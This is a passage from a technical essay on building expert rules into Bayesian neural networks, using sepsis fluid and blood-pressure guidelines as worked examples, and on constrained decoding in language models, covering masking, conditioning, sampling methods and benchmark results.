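Suppose that a rule lowers the log-prior of the correct network by $P$, compared with a network that obeys the rule. If each contrary record favours the correct network by $d$ in log-likelihood, the records win when their number exceeds

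$$n = \frac{P}{d}$$

It takes about 116 records to cancel the forbidden box's penalty at one sampled input. If the correct curve runs through the middle of the box at all 50 sampled inputs, it takes about 5,800. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, each record counts for a hundredth as much, and cancelling the penalty at a single input takes about 11,600 records.

For the clinical rule, the prior is equivalent to adding invented patients to the data. At each sampled input, a treatment probability of $p$ scores $p^{39}(1-p)$, which is the factor that 39 treated patients and one untreated patient would contribute to the likelihood. With $T$ sampled inputs, the rule therefore adds $40T$ invented patients.

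Take a simple network that gives every covered patient the same $p$, and suppose that staff treated a share $q$ of the $n$ real patients covered by the rule. The best $p$ falls below one half when

$$n\,(1 - 2q) > 38\,T$$

With 50 sampled inputs, this takes more than 1,900 real patients if staff treated none of them, and more than 9,500 if staff treated 40%. If staff treated at least half, no number of patients is enough.

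The formula also shows that doubling $T$ doubles the evidence needed to correct a false rule. This is a practical problem because people usually choose $T$ based on how finely they want to check the region and how much computing power they have. A team could instead ask the doctor how many patient records the rule should count for. If the answer is 200 and $T$ is 50, each sampled input should count as four records, which can be done by using $p^4$ as the score.

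Overlapping rules can get too much weight because the prior multiplies their scores as if they were independent. If three doctors submit the same rule in slightly different words, it counts three times.

### A projection layer never gives way

Suppose a layer caps an output at 3 and the true value is 5. The model still returns 3 however many records it trains on. Training raises the raw output, before the cap is applied, only until it passes 3, where the gradient vanishes. The raw output may therefore stop at 3.1 and make the rule look only slightly wrong.

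The layer gives no warning when its rule conflicts with the data, but a team can check by training a second network without the rule and comparing the two on held-out records from the constrained region. If the unconstrained network is much more accurate there, the belief behind the rule is worth rechecking. A Lagrange multiplier provides a similar warning, because it keeps rising until it offsets the effect of the records that contradict the rule. If the rule is a demand rather than a belief, a large multiplier only shows how far the model has to depart from past behaviour.

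A prior can also fail without warning when the data override the rule. Comparing the violation rate before and after training would show this.

### Fitting the noise as well as the rule

A rule can be right while the data are poor. Yang and colleagues simulated this case with the curve $5\cos(x/1.7)$. They gave a network six training points with large random errors and three constraints centred on the curve's true values. The network had enough capacity to fit both, so its predictions passed close to the noisy points as well as the constraints. The researchers describe this as overfitting. The constraints applied in only a few places and did not prevent it elsewhere.

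The settings in the paper's appendix suggest another cause. The errors had a standard deviation of 1, but the regression networks assumed output noise of 0.1, so each record counted for 100 times as much as it should have. The constraints had a standard deviation of 1.25, so one noisy record pulled on the curve about 156 times as hard as one sampled constraint point at the same distance. With the correct noise level, the ratio would have been about 1.6, and training would have pushed the network much less strongly to fit the errors.

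Yang and colleagues warn of the opposite problem in small networks, where rules and limited capacity may interact in ways that a domain expert can't see. An extreme example is a model that can only fit straight lines through the origin. Suppose the records are 1 at $x = 1$ and 2 at $x = 2$, and a rule caps the output at 1 when $x = 3$. The slope can then be at most one third, so the predictions at 1 and 2 are at most 0.33 and 0.67. A rule about one group of patients has made the predictions worse for two others. A more flexible curve could pass through both records and then drop to 1 at $x = 3$.

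They also warn that an expert could specify a rule wrongly or maliciously, and recommend making the rules public so others can review them. Review matters most where there are no records, because test accuracy can't expose a bad rule there. A lender could write a rule against a group that barely appears in the data and see almost no change in the test score. Reviewers can read a rule, unlike 24,000 weights, but they would also need to know the rule's strength and the distribution of sampled inputs, because a fair-looking rule has no effect if its strength is negligible.

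### Learning how far to trust an equation

In the method of Marsh and colleagues, which learns how strictly to enforce each linear equation, the equation acts as a noisy measurement with variance $r$, the tolerance. This measurement updates the bell curve that the network predicts for each output. For a single output with predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the equation $y = b$, the update is

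$$\mu_C = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + r}\,(\mu - b), \qquad \sigma_C^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\, r}{\sigma^2 + r}$$

At $r = 0$ the prediction is exactly $b$, as with a projection layer. As $r$ grows, the prediction approaches what the network would produce alone. The tolerance has its own prior, and training fits a distribution over it along with the weights.

Suppose the true value is 5, the network predicts 5 with a variance of 1, and an expert wrongly states that $y = 3$. The prior of Marsh and colleagues centres on a tolerance of about 0.135. At that tolerance, the prediction would become 3.24 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The false equation would make the prediction both wrong and more confident, leaving the true value five standard deviations away. The formula for $\sigma_C^2$ doesn't contain $b$, so the uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether or not the equation fits.

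Learning the tolerance can correct this. With $r = 9$, the prediction is 4.8, with a standard deviation of 0.95. For a single record of 5, the log-likelihood is about 12 higher at this tolerance than at 0.135, while the log prior is about 9 lower. One good record is therefore enough to loosen the equation's tolerance if the raw prediction stays the same.

The network can also violate the equation by predicting a very small variance. If it predicts 5 with a variance of 0.01, a tolerance of 0.135 moves the prediction only to 4.86. A small learned tolerance therefore doesn't prove that the predictions obey the equation.

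Marsh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lithium-ion battery. They ran discharges at six currents and seven temperatures, recorded 500 states of charge in each, and added noise to the outputs. The network had three inputs and eight outputs. The two equations were Kirchhoff's voltage law, which splits the battery's voltage into its components, and a heat balance.

Prediction error was almost the same as with an ordinary BNN, and coverage (the share of true values inside the predicted range) stayed at 0.99. The predicted ranges were about 12% narrower. Median violations fell by a factor of more than 100 for the voltage law and more than 10,000 for the heat balance.

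The larger improvement was for the heat balance, even though its learned tolerance hardly moved from its prior and the researchers describe the equation as retaining "appreciable slack". The units may explain this. If the tolerances are in physical units, the one for the heat balance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.37 watts per cubic metre. The ordinary network's average violation was about 175, probably mostly from the heat balance. Putting 175 and the learned tolerance into the update formula gives a remaining violation of about 0.0008, close to the reported 0.0009.

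On that interpretation, the equation was almost a hard constraint from the start, and the model could learn little about the tolerance from the data because the tolerance was too small to affect its predictions. The voltage tolerance corresponds to about 3.7 millivolts, comparable to the 2 to 5 millivolts of noise in the voltage data.

Both equations hold exactly in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles a false one. Adding a deliberately wrong equation would be easy and more informative. The method also learns only one tolerance per equation. If a law failed only at high temperatures, the model would have to loosen it everywhere or keep it too tight where it fails. A demand, such as a fairness rule, shouldn't have a learned tolerance, because biased records would teach the model to relax it.

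### Rules that contradict each other

Two reasonable rules can together forbid every output. Current advice on fluid for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, comes close to this. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, suggest at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. They note that separate guidelines from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which co-sponsors the campaign, suggest up to 30. A team that entered both as hard rules would permit only 30 millilitres per kilogram for every patient, and adding a safety margin of 0.1 to each rule would exclude even that dose.

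An output-constrained prior would hide the problem. With the usual settings for a forbidden region, and the dose in these units, a dose of 30 has a log-penalty of 5,000 at each sampled patient, while a dose of 29 or 31 has about 9,800. The network would train normally and settle near 30, because the algorithms use only differences between penalties. A team should therefore check the penalty of the best network it finds. If it is still in the thousands, the rules may be incompatible.

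Other methods fail more visibly. Rejection sampling discards every network, and Lagrange multipliers keep rising. HardNet's formula assumes that a permitted output exists at every input, so its guarantee no longer holds.

A solver can find contradictions before training, without any data or network. For one numerical output, suppose that one rule sets a lower limit $l(x)$ and another an upper limit $u(x)$. The solver looks for the input at which the lower limit exceeds the upper one by the most:

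$$\max_x\; l(x) - u(x)$$

The search covers only inputs to which both rules apply. If the maximum is positive, the rules conflict, and the solver returns an example. Suppose one doctor wants at least 5 millilitres per kilogram for each mmol/L of lactate, for levels from 2 to 10, and another wants at most 30 millilitres per kilogram for patients with heart failure. The solver maximises $5 \times \text{lactate} - 30$ and returns a heart-failure patient with a lactate of 10, for whom the lower limit is 50 and the upper limit is 30. The doctors can then decide which rule should take priority for heart-failure patients with a lactate above 6.

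With one output and one permitted interval per rule, checking every pair of rules is enough to find any conflict. With more outputs, the solver must check the rules together, because rules that are compatible in pairs can still conflict as a group. For example, any two of the rules $y_1 \ge 1$, $y_2 \ge 1$ and $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$ can hold at once, but all three cannot, since the first two require a sum of at least 2.

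This test can still miss a conflict between rules for neighbouring inputs. If outputs must be at most 1 for $x \le 0$ and at least 2 for $x > 0$, every input has a permitted output, but no continuous network can obey both rules.

### A blood-pressure rule that aged

In their 2019 clinical experiment, Yang and colleagues required treatment whenever mean blood pressure was below 65 mmHg. This has long been the standard target in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation fails, but the advice for older patients has changed. The 2012 sepsis guidelines recommended a higher target for them. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) keep 65 mmHg as the initial target for adults in general but suggest 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 and over.

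Prescott and colleagues describe the main trial behind the lower range, which analysed 2,463 patients aged 65 or older. In the group with a target of 60 to 65, 41.0% died within 90 days, compared with 43.8% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The lower-target group's pressure actually averaged 67, against 73 under usual care, so the trial supports aiming lower but provides less information about keeping a patient at 62.

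Evidence against high targets is stronger. Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients*, randomised 518 patients with septic shock in 29 Japanese hospitals. Within 90 days, 39.3% of patients with a target of 80 to 85 had died, compared with 28.6% of those with a target of 65 to 70. The researchers stopped the trial early because of signs of harm. They did not test targets below 65.

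The table compares a rule fixed at 65 with the 2026 advice for patients in septic shock who are already receiving a vasopressor.

| Age | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Rule fixed at 65 | 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | Forbids "no treatment" | Below the target range |
| 50 | 63 | Forbids "no treatment" | Within 5 mmHg of the target, which is acceptable |
| 75 | 58 | Forbids "no treatment" | Below the target range |
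| 75 | 62 | Forbids "no treatment" | Within the target range |
| 75 | 72 | Does not apply | Above the target range |

For the 75-year-old with a pressure of 62, the fixed rule would count against stopping the vasopressor even if the doctor thought the patient could do without it. Older patients could then stay on vasopressors longer, which the lower target is meant to avoid. The rule is easier to defend as a trigger for starting treatment, because Prescott and colleagues still give a pressure below 65 as an example of hypotension. But the model's only outputs were "treat" and "no treatment", so one rule had to cover both starting and stopping.

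More hospital records would probably not have corrected it. The experiment's database covers 2001 to 2012, and if staff were aiming for 65 or more at the time, the records would show them treating patients at 62, which agrees with the rule. The evidence for a lower target came from trials that deliberately departed from usual care and measured deaths, and the network had no data on the trials or the deaths.

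Someone therefore has to update the rule by hand. If age is an input, a team could lower the cut-off to 60 for patients aged 65 or older. If the rule is built into an output-constrained prior, they would then refit the network. If it is a run-time check on an ordinary network, they would change one line, and the network would already have learned from the records in the newly permitted range. Either way, the rule would still treat a patient with a value of 62 differently just before and just after their 65th birthday, which no doctor would do.

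The guideline grades are a reasonable basis for deciding how strict each rule should be. Prescott and colleagues make a strong recommendation for the general target of 65 but only a conditional one for the lower range in older patients. They describe conditional recommendations as "less likely to be suitable for rigid performance metrics or enforcement", so such advice belongs in a soft constraint, if it is encoded at all. Of the 129 statements in the 2026 edition, 46 are new since 2021, so a hospital that builds guidelines into a model also needs someone to review the rules with each new edition.

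## Can the same idea be applied to language models?

A language model writes a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one according to these probabilities. The finished text is the model's output for a prompt, so an expert can forbid certain texts for certain prompts, just as they can forbid "no treatment" for certain patients.

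### Masking one token at a time

Constrained decoding sets a token's probability to zero if no legal text could begin with what the model has written so far plus that token. It then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{1}[\,x_1 \dots x_t \text{ can still become legal}\,]}{Z_t}$$

Here $p$ is the model's own probability for the next token, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the tokens that remain. This step is called masking. What counts as "legal" is usually defined by a grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language, or by a schema, which lists the fields of a form and the values each may hold. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next.

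Every text the model finishes is then legal, whatever the model's weights. A text can still be illegal if the model reaches its length limit before finishing, for instance because it opened brackets and never closed them.

Masking adds little computing time when the rule is a grammar. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models, which followed a schema in 79% to 93% of cases without masking and in 100% with it. One masking program, XGrammar, generally slowed generation by less than 4%. Another, Outlines, slowed most of the models by 9% to 13% and needed several seconds to prepare each schema.

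### Masking is not conditioning

Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, each A or B, and the only forbidden text is AB. The first token is equally likely to be A or B. After A, the model picks B 90% of the time. After B, it picks A or B with equal probability.

| Text | Model alone | Masking | Conditioning on legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| AB (forbidden) | 45% | 0% | 0% |
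| BA | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| BB | 25% | 25% | 45% |

Masking doesn't change the first step, because both A and B can begin a legal text. The software draws A half the time, and then AA is the only legal text left, so AA comes out 50% of the time. Conditioning instead divides the model's probabilities for the three legal texts by their total, 55%, so AA is still the least likely of the three.

To condition while writing from left to right, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to finish a legal text. That chance is 0.1 after A and 1 after B, so A should come first 9% of the time. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this chance the expected future grammaticality. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, because it depends on every possible continuation.

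They also measured the distortion in Mixtral, an open model. When prompted for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because a first digit of 0 left 00000 as the only option.

### The same product, over texts

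The conditional distribution has the same form as the output-constrained prior:

$$p_{\text{legal}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\Phi(x), \qquad p_{\mathcal{C}}(w) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,p(w)\prod_{t=1}^{T} g\big(x_t, f(x_t; w)\big)$$

In the left-hand formula, $x$ is a text and $\Phi(x)$ is 1 if the text obeys the rule and 0 if not. In the right-hand formula, $w$ is a network and the product scores its outputs at sampled inputs. Each formula multiplies the probability without the rule by a score for obeying it, and the software tries to sample from the result. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) interprets the left-hand formula as a posterior, with the language model as the prior and $\Phi$ as the likelihood, and also allows graded scores.

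The text version can give a guarantee because $\Phi$ checks the output the user receives, whereas a network can break a rule between the sampled inputs. The score can also be exactly zero, since drawing tokens requires no gradient. But the language model learns nothing from the rule, so a mask, unlike the prior, has no effect on cases the rule doesn't cover.

The formulas also show where masking goes wrong. It divides each text's probability by that text's own product of the $Z_t$, whereas the constant $Z'$ in the Bayesian network is the same for every $w$ and cancels. The product is 1 × 0.1 for AA and 1 × 1 for BA, so masking multiplies AA's probability by ten and leaves BA's unchanged.

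### Sampling from the conditional distribution

Rejection sampling can discard whole texts just as it discards networks. It gives the right distribution but takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is 1.8 in the toy example. In many structured tasks, fewer than 1% of a model's texts are legal, so rejection sampling would need more than 100 attempts on average.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with masking and learns from each text it draws. If it draws AA, it records that 90% of the probability after A falls on forbidden continuations, reduces the weight of A accordingly, and draws the next text with exactly the right probabilities. A real grammar forbids far more continuations, so the algorithm can need thousands of texts to find enough of them.

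In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model in advance to predict, from the parser's state, the chance that a text will finish legally. The model learns from 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar. Measured by KL divergence, the resulting distribution was on average four to five times closer to the target than masking's and about ten times closer than ASAp's. The trained correction took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

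Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts side by side, again called particles. After each masked step, it multiplies each particle's weight by $Z_t$. If five of ten particles start with A and five with B, the first five end with a weight of 0.1 each and the others with 1 each. The A texts then have a combined weight of 0.5 out of 5.5, which is the correct 9%. While writing longer texts, the algorithm also drops low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones.

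The weights can include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a half-written program. In one of Loula and colleagues' tasks, a model had to write a robot's goal in a formal language. Accuracy was 8.6% with masking and 41.9% with the full method. Correcting the weights alone made no significant difference, so the improvement came mostly from simulating the robot's plan. These checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

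*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) describes a method that avoids checking the whole vocabulary, which often exceeds 100,000 tokens. The method draws a token and checks it. If the token is illegal, the method excludes it and draws again. It typically checks two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking, with no loss of accuracy. The number of rejected tokens also gives an estimate of $Z_t$, so the method can supply the weights for sequential Monte Carlo. It works with any program that can check an unfinished text.

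*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole texts. Whenever its method, CARS, draws a text, it records every illegal token that could have come up along the way and rules those tokens out for later draws. The accepted texts follow the conditional distribution exactly, from the first one on.

All three groups used the same benchmark, in which a model translates questions into SQL, a database query language. They also used the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but their set-ups differed.

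| Method | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, corrected | Work for the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loula and colleagues, grammar weights only | 55.9% | 59.7% | 10 texts per question |
| Lipkin and colleagues | 56.9% | 60.8% | 5.3 seconds per question, up from 1.1 |
| Parys and colleagues | 52.5% | 57.8% | 1.11 texts per question |

Correcting the distortion added four or five points each time, a modest gain. The model dates from 2024, so a stronger one that rarely breaks the grammar might gain less.

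CARS looks efficient in the table because the model usually writes legal SQL anyway. When Parys and colleagues asked for test files for a database program and put the grammar in the prompt, no exact method got 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts. CARS does badly when a violation appears only late in a text, because each failure then rules out very little.

### Do strict formats make reasoning worse?

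*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) found that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, which stores data in named fields. Stricter formats generally made reasoning worse. The cause could be the masking of disallowed tokens or just the request for a format in the prompt.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of masking. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format. Letting a model reason freely and convert its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Masking occasionally caused much larger losses. GPT-5.4-nano, one of the closed models, lost 59 points on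 mathematics when its provider's software enforced the XML data format.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) questions whether format matters much. It cites a causal analysis that found format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, and argues that the same prompting technique can be harmless for strong models but very harmful for weak ones.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. If the prompt and the reasoning stay fixed and the correct answer $y^*$ is legal, then

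$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ exceeds 1. The toy example agrees: masking lowers the probability of no legal text. BA and BB stay at 25%, though conditioning would have raised them to 45%. Masking can therefore be better than no constraint and still worse than conditioning. In one of the group's tests, a model had to join the last letters of four names. Allowing only four-letter answers, in the required format, raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 60.7% to 66.1%.

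The condition that the correct answer be legal often fails in practice. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied a checker for the programming language TypeScript that rejects some valid programs, such as those that call a function before defining it. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 82.3% of the problems without the checker and 72.3% with it. When the checker blocked the line a model would naturally write next, the model could produce odd code and run out of time. In a separate experiment on syntax, a checker that accepted every valid program raised the number of correct programs by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Versions that rejected some valid programs reduced the number of correct programs by up to 97%.

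Together, these results favour masking only the final answer, with a checker that accepts every correct answer. In an extreme case from *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), one reasoning model identified no medical terms correctly when a schema covered its whole reply, including its reasoning.

### What a mask can forbid

A mask can enforce any rule that a program can check on an unfinished text, including syntax, data types, a list of allowed drug names and a range for a dose field. The lactate rule is easy to enforce because the hospital's software has the blood values before the model starts writing. For a patient the rule covers, the software can load a schema whose "decision" field accepts only "treat". Forbidding a middle range of doses is no harder, because text output doesn't have to be continuous.

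But the difference between masking and conditioning can be dangerous in a dose field. Suppose the limit is 25 and the model writes numbers digit by digit. Without a mask, it would write 30 with a probability of 90%, 20 with 9.9% and 3 with 0.1%. The mask allows "3" as the first digit because 3 is a legal dose. It then blocks the "0", so the model writes 3 about 90% of the time. Conditioning on the limit would give 20 a probability of 99%. Requiring two digits, so that 3 becomes "03", would also prevent the error.

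A mask cannot forbid false or harmful statements in free prose because no formula defines them, just as no formula defines pedestrians in an image. A list of banned words is easy to enforce, but "half a gram" gets past a ban on "500 mg". Another language model could score each draft, and sequential Monte Carlo can use such scores, but any guarantee would then apply to the score, not to the truth of the draft. A free-text "notes" field can also contradict the dose field next to it.

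Values that a schema allows are often still wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), none of 21 models got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema changed accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 points in the three models tested. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) studied models that take customers' orders. The smallest model accepted unsafe orders in 41.7% of cases with a schema and 45.0% without one. The paper recommends also checking each order at run time.

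### Clinical records

Schemas are useful in hospitals because other software has to read the model's output. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* tested three models that edit admission notes, with 70 notes and three runs each. When the prompt asked for JSON but the schema wasn't enforced, the weakest model, Mistral-7B, produced an invalid record for 21% to 26% of the notes, and 19% to 21% were still invalid after a retry. The best model failed on 1% to 3% at first and on none after a retry. With the schema enforced, all three models produced valid records for all 70 notes in every run.

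Those figures measure the form of the record, not its medical content. The Japanese study measured content by having models extract medical terms from clinical text. Across seven models, enforcing a schema changed the F1 score by between −0.014 and +0.008, so it had almost no effect on how accurately they extracted terms.

*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* describes a system designed around this limit. The system writes plain-language summaries for cancer patients. The schema fixes the headings and mandatory sections, and clinicians then review only the parts the model wrote freely.
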